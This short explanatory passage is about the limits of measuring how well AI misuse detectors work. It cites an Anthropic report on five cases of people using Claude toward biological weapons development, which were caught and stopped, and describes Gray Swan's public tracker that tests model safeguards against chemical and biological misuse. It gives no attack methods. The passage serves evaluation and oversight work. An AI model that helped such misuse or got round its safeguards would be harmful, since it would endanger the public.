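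Investigations after the fact give a partial view of what detectors miss. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026), the report includes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic found and stopped these operations, so they give only a minimum count of serious misuse. They can't be used to calculate a miss rate because the number of unnoticed cases is unknown.

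Outside testing may fill some of these gaps. In December 2026, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* described a public tracker by the startup Gray Swan, which tests models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, among other risks. Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. Like FAR.AI's leaderboard, such a tracker measures the protected model and its detectors together. Testers would need the developer's permission to run the same attacks with a probe switched off to measure what it contributes.
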